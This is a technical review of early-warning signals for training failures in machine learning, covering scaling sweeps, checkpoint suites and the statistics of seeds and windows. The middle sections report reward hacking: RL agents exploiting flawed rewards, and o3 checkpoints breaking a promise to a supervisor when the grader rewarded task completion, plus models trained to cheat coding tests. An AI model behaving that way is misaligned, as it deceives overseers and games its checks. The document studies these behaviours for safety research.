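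This method uses a sweep to improve an alarm within a run. A developer cannot use it to decide whether to start the larger run, because the alarm depends on that run's own loss. The developer also has to estimate the final loss during training. A departure can also be harmless. For example, the curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't coincide, but only because their settings did not match in the required way.

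### Higher rewards and worse performance

A run that exploits a flawed reward may trigger none of these alarms, since training can go smoothly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on rewards that differed slightly from what the designers wanted, then measured the true objective separately. They wrote nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments (road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid) and varied the agents' parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude.

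In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true objective includes short journeys, but the agent received a reward for high average speed. Small agents learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that it wouldn't slow the others. Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and all 20 would travel at 27 if another merged. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the average speed is 28.5, so the agent earns a higher reward even though the car's passengers never arrive.

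In the COVID simulation, the reward did not include the political cost of restrictions. The larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but the policy would have been unpopular.

Larger agents did worse on the true objective with five of the nine flawed rewards. The drop was sudden in four of those cases (three in traffic and one in the COVID simulation) and gradual with the diabetes reward. Neither Riverraid reward caused a drop as agents grew, but one of them caused performance on the true objective to improve and then decline during training. An agent can therefore pass a check across model sizes and still fail when it trains for longer.

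Pan and colleagues also tested whether a poor match between the flawed reward and the true objective explained the drops. They computed the correlation between the two over 30 trials for each agent and found that it was usually strongly positive, even in agents that exploited the reward. A high correlation in small agents would therefore not have been a reliable sign of safety.

They then proposed a detection task. A person first approves a small or medium-sized agent as trustworthy. A detector then compares the probabilities that this agent and a new one give to each action in the same situations. The more the probabilities differ, the higher the new agent's score. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for three ways of measuring the difference.

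| Environment and flaw | Agents (problematic) | Mean difference, Jensen–Shannon | Mean difference, Hellinger | Range of differences, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
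| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector scored below 0.6 on at least one task, and none was best on every task. The samples are also small. The first row has 7 × 3 = 21 possible pairs of a problematic agent and an acceptable one, and a score of 0.81 means the detector ranked 17 of those pairs correctly. The researchers left out agents that were hard to classify, which probably made the task easier. A basic weakness of the approach is that a better agent may also act differently from the trusted one.

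More importantly for a sweep, the detectors only work on agents that have already been trained, so they could help a developer decide whether to deploy a large agent, but not whether to train it. Forecasting the drop would require a measurement that predicts it from agents below the threshold, but Pan and colleagues concluded that such transitions come with little prior warning.

### Reward-seeking across one training run

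Language models now learn partly through reinforcement learning, usually with an automated grader that scores their answers. A model that seeks high scores and one that follows its developers' wishes behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

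The experiment used two copies of each checkpoint, with each copy fine-tuned on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

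| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The checkpoints came from a single reinforcement-learning run of o3, an older OpenAI model, without safety training. The team also tested harmless preferences about coding style at four stages of the run. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model sided more with the grader as training continued, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

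The gap measures reward-seeking at each checkpoint, but the study did not test whether an early checkpoint could predict reward-seeking at a later one. Four stages of one run are also too few to tell a gradual increase from an abrupt one.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap might warn that a model is starting to exploit its reward. They took two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests and compared them with the original versions. The average gap on one coding preference rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. However, they measured the gap after the models had learned to cheat, and they say further work is needed to show whether the method can detect cheating during training.

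Such monitoring could require a lot of fine-tuning. The coding-style tests required 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, although the honesty test needs only two. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the invented documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, still recommends auditing checkpoints during training, because a reward-seeking model may do well on ordinary safety tests.

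The model's internal representations might provide a warning sign that takes fewer resources to monitor. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. The difference would be a precursor if it regularly grew before the model's behaviour changed.

### Reinforcement-learning dashboards

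Developers more often rely on statistics that their training software already records. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes runs on one or a few graphics processors and explains how to diagnose them by symptom. For example, if entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma recommends first checking entropy, reward spread and response length.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If it falls too far, the model keeps producing nearly the same answers and has few alternatives to learn from. Entropy can also explode, so an alarm needs both a lower and an upper limit. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30, which left little time to establish a normal range.

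The spread of rewards is harder to interpret, because it can fall either when the model is failing at nearly everything or when it has mastered the questions. If each answer scores either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.22 when either 5% or 95% are.

In both cases learning slows down. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question and learn from the differences in reward. If a model answers correctly 95% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be correct about 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. An alarm based on the spread of rewards would therefore go off in many successful runs unless the developer also checked the average reward.

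Even that check can mislead. In another of Verma's examples, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma also warns that a run can fail while the dashboard looks fine. Because the book is organised around runs that broke, its examples are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for estimating how reliable an alarm is. The dashboards track only the current run, so they can't be used to forecast how a larger model will behave.

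### Warnings within a single response

The shortest-range warnings apply within a single answer. Language models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested whether an alarm could come before the first token of the loop. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and collected 10 responses to each of 3,630 prompts. They then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activity at each token, to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop.

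They set each threshold on separate validation data so that at most 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm. The random alarms had the same limit. The table shows results for the simplest probes on new responses from the same sources.

| Model | Looping responses with an alarm | First alarm came before the loop | Same share for random alarms | Median first alarm | Healthy responses with an alarm |
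|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before | 5.4% |
| Mistral | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after | 5.2% |

On Mistral, the alarm caught nearly every loop, but usually after the loop had begun. The area under the ROC curve does not reflect this delay: it was above 0.99 for all three models. A rule that raised an alarm only when a response reached the length limit also scored above 0.99, even though it could never warn of a loop in advance. When the researchers ranked 27 probes on Apertus by area under the curve, the order agreed only weakly with a ranking by how much of the period before a loop each probe flagged.

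About 3% of the Apertus test responses contained a loop. At that rate, 1,000 responses would include about 30 with loops, all of which would raise an alarm. About 54 healthy responses would also raise one, so only about 36% of the alarms would be correct. This might be acceptable if the developer only generates the response again, which is much less disruptive than stopping a training run.

The warnings did not carry over well to new kinds of prompt. On two sources held out of training, false alarms stayed below 1%, but only 20% of the simple probe's alarms on Llama and 12% on Mistral came before the loop. An alarm can therefore keep a low false-alarm rate in new conditions and still usually come too late to serve as a warning.

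Some of the probe's apparent ability to predict loops may come from response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well by tracking the length of the text. Lead time also depends on how the start of the event is defined. De Negri and colleagues counted a loop from its first token, before any repetition was visible, and a later starting point would make every alarm seem earlier. The choice of starting point also affected lead time in the lake experiment with added bass.

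## Whether sweeps and checkpoint series contain enough data

Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of replicates at each model size, but few researchers can do that. Most rely on public suites, families of models released with their training checkpoints. Simple formulas give a rough estimate of how many seeds, sizes and checkpoints the indicators need, and therefore of whether those suites are large enough.

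### Estimating a variance from a few seeds

In a sweep, the most natural indicator is the spread between replicates, so a developer has to estimate a variance at each model size. If the scores are roughly normal, the estimate from n seeds has a relative standard error of

√(2/(n − 1))

With three seeds, the error in the variance estimate is as large as the variance itself. The table also shows how often a one-sided F-test at the 5% level would detect a real rise in variance between two model sizes. In the yeast experiment, the standard deviation more than doubled, so the variance rose more than fourfold.

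| Seeds per size | Relative standard error | Chance of detecting a doubled variance | Chance of detecting a fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 10% | 17% |
| 10 | 47% | 25% | 63% |
| 30 | 26% | 58% | 98% |
| 50 | 20% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 14% | 96% | Over 99% |

The formula understates the error when runs split into successes and failures. If 2% of runs succeed, the estimated variance depends almost entirely on how many successes occur in the sample, and its relative standard error with 100 seeds is about 69%, rather than the 14% the formula gives.

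A developer might instead look for a steady rise in variance over several model sizes. If nothing is changing, the variances at four sizes are equally likely to fall in any of 24 orders, so they rise at every step one time in 24. A developer who tracks 20 unrelated behaviours would then get about 0.8 false alarms on average, and at least one 57% of the time. Keeping that chance below 5% would take at least six sizes, since six variances rise at every step only one time in 720.

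This rule also misses real changes. Suppose the true variance doubles at each step, rising eightfold across the four sizes. With ten seeds per size, the variance estimates would be in the right order only slightly more than half the time.

In practice, the behaviours are related because every test uses the same models, so one faulty run can raise the variance on many tests at once. For example, van der Wal and colleagues found two unusual runs among the multi-seed Pythia models, both at 410 million parameters, the largest of the five sizes. A single run three standard deviations from the other nine nearly doubles the variance, and a developer could easily mistake that increase for a warning at the top of the sweep.

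### Why overlapping windows exaggerate trends

Suppose a developer applies the standard procedure to 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, with a sliding window of 50. The window has 51 positions, but the first and last are the only two with no checkpoints in common.

If the system is steady and its fluctuations are independent, the variance in the window is very close to a random walk, which tends to drift. Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of about 0.1 for 51 independent values, but about 0.5 for a random walk. An ordinary 5% test for a rising trend would then give a false alarm more than a third of the time.

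Simulating steady records, as Dakos and colleagues did, corrects the false-alarm rate but adds no information. The two separate windows still give only two independent estimates of the variance. These estimates become less precise as recovery slows, because neighbouring values become more alike. When the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.8, 50 checkpoints give only about as much information about the variance as 11 independent ones.

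### Pythia's missing checkpoints

Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. How useful this series is depends on when the reversal happens.

In all five Pythia suites that Howe examined, induction heads and the ability to copy appeared between steps 512 and 1,000. Only 11 checkpoints precede this change, and the gaps between them keep doubling. At most three of them are evenly spaced (steps 0, 256 and 512, for example), which is too few to compute a usable autocorrelation.

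Other well-studied abilities appear soon afterwards. Van der Wal and colleagues cite research that found several internal mechanisms forming in Pythia models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, when there are at most five evenly spaced checkpoints. A window covering half the record so far doesn't contain the recommended 30 to 50 observations until between steps 60,000 and 100,000.

The gaps between checkpoints also make the timing of events uncertain. Baherwani and colleagues could only estimate that each new ability appeared halfway between the last checkpoint without it and the first one with it. After step 1,000, that estimate can be wrong by up to 500 steps. Howe argues that public suites can't test forecasts for individual runs because they have one run per configuration. The multi-seed Pythia runs fix that problem but have the same checkpoint spacing. In Howe's own thirty runs, the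 latest event came 1.31 times as late as the earliest. If copying varied by a similar amount between the Pythia seeds, all ten events at a given size could fall between steps 512 and 1,000, and their order would be unknown.

### Other public suites

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) has more model sizes than Pythia but fewer seeds. It includes models of 14 sizes trained on each of 25 text corpora, with three seeds for each combination. The resulting 1,050 runs have more than 30,000 checkpoints, an average of about 29 per run.

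However, only the largest models, with 1 billion parameters, have three complete runs on every corpus. Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third seeds of the smaller models at 25% of the target compute budget. Because of the resulting gaps, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares the 150-million-parameter models at step 37,500, which every seed had reached, although one run continued to step 351,260. According to *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), the last released checkpoint of the 750-million-parameter models is only about 41% of the way through their planned training data.

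The OLMo models are larger, but each size has essentially one run. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of OLMo and similar models. This was expected to be enough to find the order in which skills appear, but it is too few for a sliding window. *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* provides checkpoints every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps of training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, generated these after the original run had finished.

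Delphi, one of two newer suites that appeared in 2026, comes from Marin, an open project for training language models. *Meta Models* (2026) counts 88 Delphi runs. Of these, 81 used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations of compute, three used 10²¹, three used 10²² and one used 10²³. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that Delphi's scaling laws predict models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. That makes Delphi a good test of extrapolation, but three seeds at each of two compute levels can't show whether the spread between seeds grows with compute.

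On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced a suite of five models, each a different size, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The suite is meant as a modern successor to Pythia. A line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points.

| Suite | Model sizes | Seeds per size | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
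| Pythia | 10, from 14M to 12B | 1 | 154 per run |
| Multi-seed Pythia | 5, from 14M to 410M | 10 | 154 per run |
| DataDecide | 14, from 4M to 1B | 3 on each of 25 corpora, many incomplete | About 29 per run |
| OLMo 2 | Includes 1B, 7B and 13B | 1 | Every 1,000 steps early in the 1B model |
| Delphi | Many, up to 25B | 3 at 10²¹ and at 10²² operations | Some from during training |
| Olmicro | 5, from 275M to 2.7B | 1 | 1,707 in all, mostly every 1,000 steps |

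The densest series that van der Wal and colleagues list is an older set of ten runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 600 checkpoints each but only two sizes. They also mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but nobody has released their checkpoints. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026) needed models that differ only in their seed. The team used Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, but still trained a family of small models of their own.

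DataDecide has only three seeds per corpus at each model size, but pooling the variances from its 25 corpora may make it more useful. If the spread between seeds is about the same on every corpus, pooling cuts the relative standard error of the variance estimate from 100% to 20%, the same as having 51 seeds on one corpus. This works only if the break comes at a similar size on every corpus. For the smaller models, the variances must also be computed at a step that all three seeds reached.

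### How often to measure

A lake simulation gives some idea of how close together measurements must be. In *Timing matters*, Gsell, Teurlincx and colleagues (2023) used a detailed lake model in which the phosphorus supply rose slowly for 50 years. Around year 43, algae took over and the underwater plants disappeared. A second simulation ran the process in reverse.

The researchers analysed the ten years before each shift, sampling 23 variables at intervals from daily to yearly. Daily sampling gives about 3,650 observations, monthly 120, quarterly 40 and half-yearly 20. With daily data, autocorrelation and standard deviation rose in every variable, except for the autocorrelation of predatory fish in the reverse simulation. For algae, the rise in autocorrelation was visible in monthly samples but not in quarterly or half-yearly ones. The sampling interval affected standard deviation much less.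 Gsell and colleagues recommend sampling at least once a month.

Yearly samples seemed to work again, perhaps because the researchers took them all in summer, when the algae were growing. But with ten yearly values and a window half the length of the record, there are only six overlapping windows, so some of those trends may be due to chance. The 23 variables also belong to one food web, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 23 independent variables would be.

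By this standard, a typical DataDecide run, with 29 checkpoints, falls between half-yearly and quarterly sampling, where autocorrelation failed. The 143 evenly spaced checkpoints in a Pythia run are comparable to monthly sampling, but only for an event near the end of training. Real checkpoints would probably do worse than this comparison suggests, because the simulation had no measurement error. The simulation also included only two transitions and no uneventful lakes, so it can't show whether frequent sampling reduces false alarms.

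### Why training breaks the assumptions

More checkpoints would not solve every problem. In a lake, strong resemblance between successive measurements can mean that recovery is slow. But successive checkpoints resemble each other because each one starts from the previous one's weights and changes them only slightly.

Consecutive checkpoints also grow more alike in healthy runs. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far the internal representations of seven kinds of linguistic information shifted from one checkpoint to the next. At all five model sizes, the shifts shrank from about step 10,000 until the end of training. An analyst who expected autocorrelation to rise before a transition could mistake this normal pattern for a warning.

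The learning rate adds a second false trend. Each training step shrinks any disturbance to the weights along a given direction by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The random choice of text adds noise in proportion to η. When ηλ is small, the autocorrelation between checkpoints k steps apart is about exp(−ηλk), and the variance is proportional to η/λ. In the table, λ is constant and ηλ starts at 0.001.

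| Learning rate, relative to the start | Autocorrelation between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart | Variance, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Pythia's learning rate rises briefly and then falls along a cosine curve for the rest of the run. The fall alone would raise the autocorrelation, even if no solution were losing stability. Requiring the variance to rise too would prevent this false alarm, but it could hide a real change. If λ halved while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its value, the variance would still fall by 80%.

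The learning-rate schedule also affects test scores. In an earlier model, Marin kept the learning rate high and lowered it for 1,000 steps in every 10,000, because scores from the low-rate phases reflect the model's actual performance. That leaves about 20 comparable scores over the first 200,000 steps. Magnusson and colleagues left intermediate checkpoints out of their loss curves because accounting for the schedule would have required more parameters in the equation.

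Learning rates also differ between models in a sweep. The Delphi recipe uses a lower rate for longer training runs. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* gives a correction that halves the rate for every tenfold increase in tokens. A model trained at half the rate takes about twice as many steps to recover from the same disturbance, so recovery times in such a sweep would rise with scale even if nothing else changed.

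Finally, test scores contain sampling noise because each test has a limited number of questions. If a model gets half of 1,000 independent questions right, its score has a sampling variance of 2.5 squared percentage points. Models trained from different seeds answer the same questions, which might cancel half of this variance. If the true variance between seeds then doubles from 1 to 2, the measured variance rises only from 2.25 to 3.25. Detecting that rise 80% of the time takes about 180 seeds per model size, compared with about 53 if the scores contained no noise. With 10,000 questions, about 60 seeds are enough, so lengthening the test is far cheaper than training more models.

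Averaging over several checkpoints also reduces noise. Magnusson and colleagues averaged the last 10% of checkpoints to get a steadier final loss. This is sensible for estimating a trend, but it removes the fluctuations that an indicator is supposed to measure.

### A data set that could test the indicators

These numbers suggest what a fair test would need:

- **Ten model sizes, from 20 million to about 450 million parameters.** Each model is 1.4 times the size of the one before. Doubling would be too coarse if warnings appear only close to a break, as they did in the yeast. Each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, so model size and training data grow together.
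- **Sixty seeds per size.** This is enough to detect a doubled variance about 80% of the time if the tests are long.
- **Two versions of the training text.** One contains what a model needs to learn a set of planted tasks, such as counting or copying. The other leaves it out, as in Howe's blocked runs.
- **At least 40 tasks with a trend break and 120 without one.** The researchers use half of each group to set alarm thresholds and the other half to score them. If none of the 60 uneventful test cases raises an alarm, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 5%. Each task has 10,000 questions.
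- **A thousand evenly spaced measurements in each run.** An event a tenth of the way through would then have 100 measurements before it. To save storage, the researchers keep the weights at every tenth measurement only.
- **A constant learning rate after a short warm-up.** The rate should be the same at every size if possible. To get final scores, the researchers lower it briefly in a copy of each model.

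This comes to 1,200 runs. Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, that is 120N², or about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ for each of the largest models. All the runs together need about 6 × 10²¹ operations, half of them for the largest models. This total is about 6% of the compute of the largest Delphi run.

The GPU time needed is less certain. Ai2 trained its 2.7-billion-parameter Olmicro model in about a week on 128 Nvidia B300 GPUs. At the same speed, the 1,200 runs would take roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, but training small models rarely uses a GPU so efficiently. DataDecide took about 820,000 hours on older H100 GPUs for perhaps 10²³ operations, and at that rate the new data set would need around 50,000 hours. An academic group with a large grant might be able to afford either amount.

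Tuning could take more compute than the runs themselves. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings per model size to fit a reliable loss curve, while this design has only 120 runs per size. The researchers could avoid most of the tuning by starting from the settings that Magnusson and colleagues used, which come from tested rules for choosing the batch size and learning rate at each size. They would still have to check that a constant learning rate works about as well.

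Finding enough tasks is harder. Researchers know only a few planted tasks that break at these sizes, and 40 variations on counting and addition would not be 40 independent cases. Some of the 40 should also be reversals rather than breakthroughs, but most known reversals in language models appear at larger sizes. Scaling the design up to 7 billion parameters, with the same number of sizes and seeds, would take about 250 times as much compute.

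Existing suites contain some of the necessary data. The multi-seed Pythia runs provide ten seeds at five sizes, enough for a pilot study of large changes in the spread between seeds. DataDecide's 25 corpora and ten benchmarks give 250 scaling curves, many of which probably contain no reversal, so researchers could start measuring false-alarm rates without training any models. Magnusson and colleagues report that the curves for different corpora often cross, though it is hard to tell real crossings from noise. Howe's released data add 118 small language-model runs with frequent internal measurements.

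DataDecide is less suitable for recovery tests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* notes that the DataDecide release omits the optimiser's internal state, which a researcher needs to resume training exactly. Ai2 says researchers can resume training from Olmicro's checkpoints. Researchers could later use Delphi to test whether an indicator chosen on small models still works at a thousand times the compute. No suite yet combines dozens of seeds, closely spaced sizes and matching runs in which the break cannot happen.
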